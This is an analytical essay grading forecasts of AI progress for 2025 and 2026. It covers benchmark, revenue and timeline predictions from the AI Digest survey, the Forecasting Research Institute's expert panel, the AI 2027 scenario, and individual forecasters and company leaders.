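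On Cybench, some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the recent trend. Others wrongly guessed that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a system that wins hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. The 82% comes from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, as Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence.

Respondents also started from the wrong number. The organisers told them the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large. Measured from 45%, the gain implied by their actual forecast of 62% was only 46% of the gain that occurred.

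The OSWorld forecasts depended on what people thought the test measured. Those who forecast low scores thought it required visual skills that language models lacked, while those who forecast high scores saw engineering problems that companies could solve with time and effort. Epoch AI agrees with the second group, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

### What the o3 announcement did to the forecasts

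On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The organisers treated the score as 24% after allowing for its cost. This was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among respondents who had answered before the announcement.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%.

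| FrontierMath | Before o3 | After o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best known score | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast | About 10% | About 50% |
| Signed error | About −30 points | About +10 points |
| Share of the gain forecast | About 0.2 | About 1.6 |
| Error of a no-change forecast | −38.7 points | −16.7 points |

The survey's overall median of 40% for FrontierMath was only 0.7 points from the outcome because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3, and 275 answered after. If OpenAI had announced o3 a week earlier, more people would have answered afterwards, and the combined median would probably have been further from the outcome. This small error is therefore poor evidence that anyone could forecast FrontierMath accurately.

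The later group's error was about a third the size of the earlier group's, but most of that improvement came from the announcement. A forecast of no change from the best known score would have been off by 38.7 points before the announcement and 16.7 points after it. The later group still improved more on that baseline, removing about two fifths of its error, compared with a little over a fifth for the earlier group.

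The 24% figure may also have caused part of the later group's overshoot. It was based on OpenAI's own evaluation, but the organisers resolved the question using Epoch AI's evaluations, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. If respondents included those five extra points in their forecasts, the difference between evaluators explains about half of their error.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst also overestimated progress on FrontierMath, predicting that scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The analyst considered even 75% reasonable, partly because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The analyst later blamed an overreaction to o3's jump in performance and the assumption that the difficulty levels matched how hard the problems were for AI systems.

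For the other benchmarks, Binksmith and colleagues say that forecasts made after the announcement were generally more bullish, but they give the split only in charts. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, compared with 55% in the original survey materials. The organisers did not count OpenAI's score because o3 had taken the best of five attempts, and the record under their rules was 62% at the end of December. Respondents could have started from any of these figures, and their written reasons show that some used the lowest and others the highest. The gain implied by the 88% forecast was 1.27 times the actual gain if measured from 55%, and 1.77 times if measured from 71.7%.

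The leaderboard ranks give a rough idea of how much the extra information helped across all the questions. The AI Futures Project published ranks for three of its staff, both overall and among those who answered before or after the announcement. One came 16th overall and 14th among the later respondents, so only two of the top 16 had answered earlier. Another came 41st overall and eighth among the earlier respondents, so the top 41 included eight of the 138 earlier respondents and 33 of the 275 later ones. Later respondents were about twice as likely to finish in the top 41, although the period they had to forecast was at most seven weeks shorter.

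Having more information did not help on every question. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to its own users, and its community forecasts in November 2025 were closer than the open survey's medians on Cybench (73.9%), OSWorld (72%) and revenue ($20.6 billion). They were further off on SWE-bench Verified (90.2%), RE-Bench (1.22) and especially FrontierMath (59.8%), where the community forecast was 19 points too high. The comparison is weak because some of those forecasts may have been months old by then and the set had only 11 followers. Still, it suggests that high expectations for FrontierMath were not limited to the weeks after o3.

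### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

Respondents' largest underestimate was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They forecast $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's total. Some respondents could have confused the two. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI found, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were unclear. But most people probably multiplied the starting figure, which was annualised, by a growth rate, so the confusion would hardly have affected their answers.

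The starting figure was a bigger problem. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the organisers' figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from growth that few expected, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in the year. As with Cybench, an out-of-date starting value made a large underprediction worse.

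Respondents expected public concern about technology to rise more than it did. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. About 0.4% named computers or advancing technology in 2024, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%. Epoch AI puts the outcome at about 0.6%, though the figure depends on which months are averaged. Cotra cites 1% for December alone. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents picked a small round number.

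The remaining questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated how dangerous the company's models could be as low, medium, high or critical. For each of four areas, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
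| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored | |

The two correct forecasts resolved in early 2025, when OpenAI reported medium ratings for o3-mini and Deep Research. Respondents got the weapons forecast wrong partly because they misjudged the threshold. OpenAI would assign a high rating if a model could help an expert develop a novel threat, or if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known one. Many respondents focused on the novel threat, which they rightly considered unlikely, and underestimated how much models would help beginners.

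But scoring the weapons question required a judgment call, because OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion and rating biological and chemical risks differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unscored, but they later resolved it as yes. Without it, the survey would have only two scored risk questions, both forecast on the right side of 50%. The risk questions also asked how a company would rate its own products, so they measure AI capabilities only indirectly.

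### Early and late timelines scored about the same

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others, including on FrontierMath, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their mean score was −0.014, against +0.059 for those with later dates, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

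High forecasts presumably helped on Cybench and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about human-level AI, because some may see high scores as weak evidence that AI can do a whole job. This makes it hard to accept the AI Futures Project's suggestion that accurate benchmark forecasts, taken naively, put AI on track for its respondents' median date of 2030. Respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI were equally accurate on the benchmarks, so the same argument would support their dates too.

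### One year's results are closely linked

With 421 respondents, the survey gives a stable estimate of what this group believed, but they were all forecasting the same year. Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers were positively correlated, so people who gave a high forecast for one measure tended to do the same for others. The outcomes were correlated too, because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest.

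Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five weeks before the deadline, and the model set the final record on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. If the company had waited until January, both outcomes would probably have been lower. The same forecasts would then have missed Cybench by less and SWE-bench by more.

The respondents' uncertainty ranges have the same limitation. About a third of those who answered each question gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did, although the OSWorld figure may predate the correction. On revenue, only 58% did. Because all the ranges for a question were tested against the same outcome, a result close to 80% shows that the outcome was unsurprising. Only results from many years could show that the ranges were the right width.

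These respondents were more optimistic about AI than most people, but they underpredicted revenue by almost half and Cybench by 20 points, so at least in 2025 optimists did not generally expect too much. One year of results can't show whether the group leans one way over time. The organisers repeated the survey in January 2026 with questions about the end of that year, which will give a second year to compare.

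## The expert panel forecasting 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's survey is annual and open to anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, chose the forecasters for its own panel and has asked them five or six questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds, or waves. All of the panel's forecasts are later forecasts. Because the same people answer in successive waves, the panel should eventually show whether forecasters learn from their misses, which the tournament couldn't.

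### Who the panelists are

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one wave: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it invited highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, company staff and analysts at think tanks. Computer scientists and company staff make up fewer than half of the experts, so the panel differs from the researchers whom AI Impacts surveys. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

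Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute also uses proper scoring rules to reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, compared with 90 minutes per survey for the median superforecaster and 29 for the median member of the public. Participants in the 2022 tournament typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts.

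People with certain views may have been more willing to join the panel. Of the experts who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the invited group and report that this barely changes the results, but weighting can't correct for differences between the company employees who answered and those who didn't.

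On most numerical questions, each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The expert forecasts below are medians of the experts' 50th percentiles, so they don't show that the experts often disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from panelists' own uncertainty and the rest from differences between panelists.

### The forecasts that can be judged

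The institute appears not to have published an accuracy score for the panel. After the fourth wave, it had yet to determine which panelists had been most accurate. Individual forecasts can be compared with results, though some results are only lower bounds.

| Question | Forecast made | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | June–August 2025 | 31% | Close to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
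| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | June–August 2025 | 55% | Close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026, probably on corrected problems |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | By early November 2025 | About 4% | About 4% | About 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | Under 23% | Under 23% | At least 33% |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |
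| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Undated | — | $90 billion | — | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 4% for work hours is what Todd says most panelists expected, so the groups may have differed a little.

### FrontierMath

Panelists in the first wave knew that the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 19%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 40.7% for the end of the year. The experts had forecast 31%, which was 9.7 points too low, and the public had forecast 27%, which was 13.7 points too low. The experts therefore predicted 55% of the gain from 19%, and the public 37%.

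For the experts this was a moderate miss. The median expert put the 25th percentile at 23.3% and the 75th at 41.3%, so the result was just inside that range, at about the 74th percentile. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament did about as well on MATH and MMLU, where the results fell at their 79th and 75th percentiles. But they were forecasting more than two years ahead, compared with about half a year for the panel.

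Trend extrapolation would have done slightly better than the median expert. The best score was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in mid-April 2025, and a straight line through those points reaches about 34% at the end of 2025. One panelist thought the score had been rising by around five points every couple of months, which leads to about 40%, though Murphy and colleagues note that the real pace had been a little slower. Panelists with low forecasts often argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat end of the S-curve. That argument is hard to reconcile with a score of 19%, because an S-curve is steepest at 50%.

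Respondents to the open survey who answered after the o3 announcement had expected about 50%. They started from a score of 24%, while the panel started from 19%, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

The panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 look much worse. Experts expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports 94% by September 2026. That is above the median expert's 75th-percentile forecast for 2030, which was 93%.

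That comparison probably mixes two versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in June 2026. If none of those could be solved as first written, a flawless system would have scored about 57% on the old version, barely above the experts' forecast for 2027. Some of the faults were probably less serious, so the highest possible score was likely above that. The experts' error on the test they were shown may therefore have been smaller than the gap between their forecast and 94%, but they clearly expected much slower progress on problems this hard.

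### AI at work

The third wave asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, while Todd reports 5.7%. Panelists were given a starting value of 2%, so they forecast a little over half of the reported gain.

But the starting value was out of date. It came from an early version of a paper by Bick and colleagues. The estimate in the later version is between 1.6% and 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A panelist who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double, a rise of two points. Doubling 4.1% gives 8.2%, which would have been 2.5 points too high, while adding two points gives 6.1%, which would have been 0.4 points too high.

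The stated forecast was too low and should be scored as too low, but it is weak evidence that panelists underestimated how fast AI was spreading through workplaces. The range in the revised paper is also five points wide, about three times the size of the miss. Wrong starting values had already distorted the open survey's forecasts for Cybench and revenue.

### Scoring a year that hasn't ended

Only some questions about 2026 can be judged before 31 December. Several are about the best result achieved by the end of the year, and the record can only rise. Once the record has passed a forecast, that forecast is too low, and its final error will be at least as large as the current gap. If the record is still below the forecast, the forecast may turn out too high, too low or exactly right.

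A check before the deadline can therefore find underpredictions but never overpredictions. This is early-resolution bias in another form.

The fourth wave is an example of this selection. Its coding question drew attention because AI had already beaten the forecast. The wave also included questions about hiring of junior staff at 15 large technology companies, the value of AI companies per employee, and the capacity of the world's largest data centres. All three have forecasts for 2026, which cannot be scored until the year is over.

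### Fifteen coding problems

The panel forecast the best AI score on the "Hard" tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores may be lower, but the institute says the forecasting question will resolve at 33% or more. The 2026 forecast is thus at least 19 points too low, and a model reached the 2030 figure about five years early.

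The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it cites similar misses in the 2022 tournament. A commenter on the post objected that the Hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a large improvement on any single earlier model but only two more than the earlier models had solved together.

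A forecast of 14% means about two problems out of 15, which was about three too low. Luck matters a lot in a test this small. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question also counts the best result from any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

The objection weakens the claim that coding ability jumped, but it doesn't excuse the forecast. Panelists were predicting the best score on this test, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for one model having a lucky run. The four models had succeeded on different problems, which suggested that a score of 20% was already within reach.

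Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set in his text. On 15 problems, 53% would be eight correct answers. The institute would presumably have used a score of 53% if one had existed when it wrote its post, so Todd's figure may come from a later evaluation, perhaps on another quarter's problems. The two accounts don't give enough information to confirm this. The 33% figure is safer because its problem set is known, and it is enough to show that the forecast was too low. If 53% also counts, the error is at least 39 points.

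The other two groups' forecasts were also inaccurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, notes that his forecast of 23% was well above the average among experts, superforecasters and the public.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The panel forecast the record length at which a model succeeds four times in five, which was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

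On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a score of 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's forecast had therefore proved too low within three weeks of the survey opening. The other two forecasts were higher and could still prove too high or too low. If no model beats Mythos by the end of December, experts will have overpredicted by 18 minutes. A score above 3.5 hours by then would mean all three groups had forecast too low. Todd says that AI reached three hours in April, probably because he counts from the model's release rather than METR's update.

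The forecasts implied a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is growth of about 3.2 times a year. Some panelists had written in the first wave that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Those rates would have given about 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of 2026, so the median forecast was a little below the low end.

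The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at the same success rate. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. At the pace implied by the experts' forecast for 2026, a model would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, so with a median of 2030 they expected growth to slow considerably after 2026. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, whereas in 2022 they had been more cautious than the AI experts on every AI result that could be scored.

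### Revenue

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that the actual figure had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can fall, so the forecast could still prove right or too high, but only if revenue at the end of the year is at least a tenth below its July level.

The superforecasters did expect very fast growth. At the end of 2025 the two companies and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, so $90 billion was roughly triple that. The size of the error depends on when they made the forecast, since in late 2025 they would have had much more growth to foresee than in the following spring. The error is in the same direction as in the open survey a year earlier.

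### Milestones without a fixed date

In the second wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The median forecast was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. If OpenAI's claimed proof on the Navier–Stokes equations is confirmed in time, the 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

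Panelists disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. One of the doubters cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Discounting the Google DeepMind statement was reasonable, because company leaders have an interest in making such announcements. But if the proof stands, the panelists who took the statement seriously were more accurate, even though the proof came from a different company.

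Another milestone involves ForecastBench, which the institute runs to compare AI models' forecasts with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster in the panel's fifth wave expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, since it maintains the list of superforecasters from which the panel recruits.

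The best models had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for an entry from the company Cassi AI was 0.41, meaning that a model exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would do at least this well about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for two xAI entries were 0.16 and 0.15. The models haven't clearly beaten the superforecasters, so the forecast of 2028 is still open, but a clear win before then now looks likely.

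A separate study found a larger forecasting error. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, biologists and superforecasters estimated when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Because this is a single milestone that came early, the result is subject to early-resolution bias and doesn't show how the same people would have done on a range of biology questions.

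### Questions that panelists will settle by vote

Some of the panel's best-known figures can't be scored against events. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of that year. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues at one point call this a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the panelists weren't asked how likely the scenario was.

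*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a panelist's forecast of the share of votes for "rapid" does not show how likely they think that scenario is. One panelist might see a 25% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 75% chance that no one will, while another is certain that a quarter of the panel will. Both would answer 25%, but the second sees no chance that "rapid" will be the majority view. The post added that many respondents had probably misread the long question, and it recommended asking directly how likely each scenario was, with separate questions for scoring. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

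The eighth wave's question about artificial general intelligence has a similar rule. It resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists, so forecasters have to predict both the technology and the panel's opinions. The median expert expects the question to resolve in 2050, if it resolves before 2100.

### What panelists changed after nine months

The institute has so far repeated one first-wave question, on how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answer on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The answers can't be scored for many years, but they show how much the same people changed their views between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

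| Group | Average level, first wave | Average level, eighth wave | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The largest share of superforecasters considered level 7 the most likely outcome in the first wave and level 8 in the eighth.

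## Scenarios and public predictions graded afterwards

Most of the panel's median forecasts that can be judged so far were too low. Overprediction is easier to find among people who published their own account of the next few years. The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems at a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, take over the company's programming and then its research, and go on to far surpass humans during 2027. The scenario gives dated figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures, so its writers could check them later.

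### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that real progress has been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group gave each measure a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October 2025, about six months later. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. Two divided by six gives a multiplier of about a third.

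When a measure falls short of its target, we can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that the open survey also used, was 72% at the start. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. These calculations are rough, and the group may have treated the details differently in its own spreadsheet.

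For a measure that rises in a straight line, the multiplier is one divided by the share of the forecast gain that occurred. A pace of 65% therefore means forecasting about 1.5 times the actual progress. The pace also gives new dates for the scenario's later events. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and at 65% of the pace those 21 months become 32, so events set in January 2027 move to December 2027. The group used this method to move its scenario's final surge, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then moved the surge to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

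### How the average changes the grade

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and different ways of averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all seven were at exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the mean to be 75%.

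The group prefers the category average because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. The average seems right for judging forecasts of what AI can do, and the choice is unlikely to be self-serving because it makes the group's own scenario look worse.

Two of the multipliers depend heavily on the baseline forecast. METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can finish 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Forecasters are normally judged on what they published, so 0.66 is the fairer score, but 1.04 is more informative about the model.

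The other is how much AI speeds up AI software research. This speed-up was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025. The group's new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the scenario.

### Benchmarks too high, revenue too low

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
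| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months too early |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | A tenth too low |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Two fifths too low |

The SWE-bench miss is large for a forecast made a few months ahead. Forecasting no change from 72% would have missed by only 2.5 points. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year, and OpenAI later found flawed problems in the benchmark, so 85% may have been close to the highest possible score.

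The scenario's revenue figures were too low, and the gap grew. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that in the September 2026 comparison the leader was Anthropic, which had already passed that figure. So even a scenario that many readers thought extreme underestimated AI companies' revenue, as the open survey's respondents had.

The written predictions are harder to grade. The group found most of them on schedule, including one that AI companies would train their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, though it acknowledges that this was already true when the scenario came out. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group estimates the real lead at zero to two months.

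A multiplier below 1 does not prove that the writers were biased. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the path its writers considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. The two differ because AI milestones can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before the forecast is made. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the writers, gave a 10% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The group uses that term for an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When a distribution is this lopsided, the most likely date is well before the median, so a scenario built on that date would predict milestones too early more than half the time, even if its writers' probabilities were correct. This can explain why predictions of milestones years away were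 too early, but it hardly applies to a benchmark score due within months.

### How the grade rose during 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo himself put it at about 75%. The estimate rose partly because they left out the older predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the scenario's worst benchmark miss no longer lowered the average.

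Some of the rise was real, judging by how the writers changed their own forecasts. Their scenario had been too fast for 2025, and they moved their dates later during that year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

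Their largest surprise came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November had been below 4% under their most aggressive model.

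The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their February grading had also put the closely related research speed-up behind schedule. Such a large shift in nine months may be due as much to poor measurement as to real change.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that the tasks AI can finish in real research work are far shorter than *AI 2027* projected. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and he measures the length of tasks, while METR estimated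 the overall speed of progress. Both could be right, in which case progress is ahead of the scenario on one measure and well behind it on another.

### Two forecasters who graded themselves

Ajeya Cotra, the grant-maker who reviewed the Hypermind contest, answered the open survey on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also expected more public concern about AI than there was. But she underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $17 billion when the outcome was about $30.5 billion.

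She says this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical use. About half of the error in her revenue forecast came from the survey's outdated starting value.

Her forecasts for 2026 point the other way on at least one benchmark. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of the year, and Todd reports 94% by September, though probably on the corrected problems. Her median forecast for the three companies' revenue was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Because she published percentiles, anyone can score that forecast after December.

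In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now judges about three of the article's figures for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too slow. They weren't formal forecasts, so the count depends on his own reading of them.

He made formal forecasts when he joined the expert panel in August 2025. Three were within his stated ranges, and two, on FrontierMath and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The panel gave forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may mean 2025, when the score was 40.7%. If so, his forecast was about nine points too low, a much smaller miss than the gap between 32% and the September 2026 score of 94%. He thinks his forecast of a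 six-hour task length at 80% success by the end of 2026 is on track, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought in percentage points instead of log-odds, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but few of his forecasts since then have come due.

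Cotra and Todd chose to publish their errors, and other forecasters with worse records may not have. Todd's result also supports his essay's argument that nearly everyone underestimated AI. Cotra forecast the end of 2025, while Todd's clearest misses extend into 2026, so some of the difference between their results may come from the years they forecast.

### Predictions by company leaders

Todd says the main group that expected too much was the heads of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. A few of their statements are specific enough to test.

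| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Disputable |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

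In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months and essentially all code within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, finds that the 90% prediction had not come true by September 2025. Under Todd's rule it had until September 2026. In January 2026 Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. That was within the rule's deadline, but it covered only some staff at one company, and his prediction was about code in general.

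Musk's prediction was more than slightly wrong. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, still gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The rule of thumb is also easy to pass. If it triples every deadline, a one-year prediction made at the end of 2024 has until the end of 2027 to come true.

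Altman's statement shows how much a forecast's grade depends on who assigns it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous scorecard, counts it as a miss. But *AI 2027* described coding agents working more like employees during 2025, and AI Futures Project graded that as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code.

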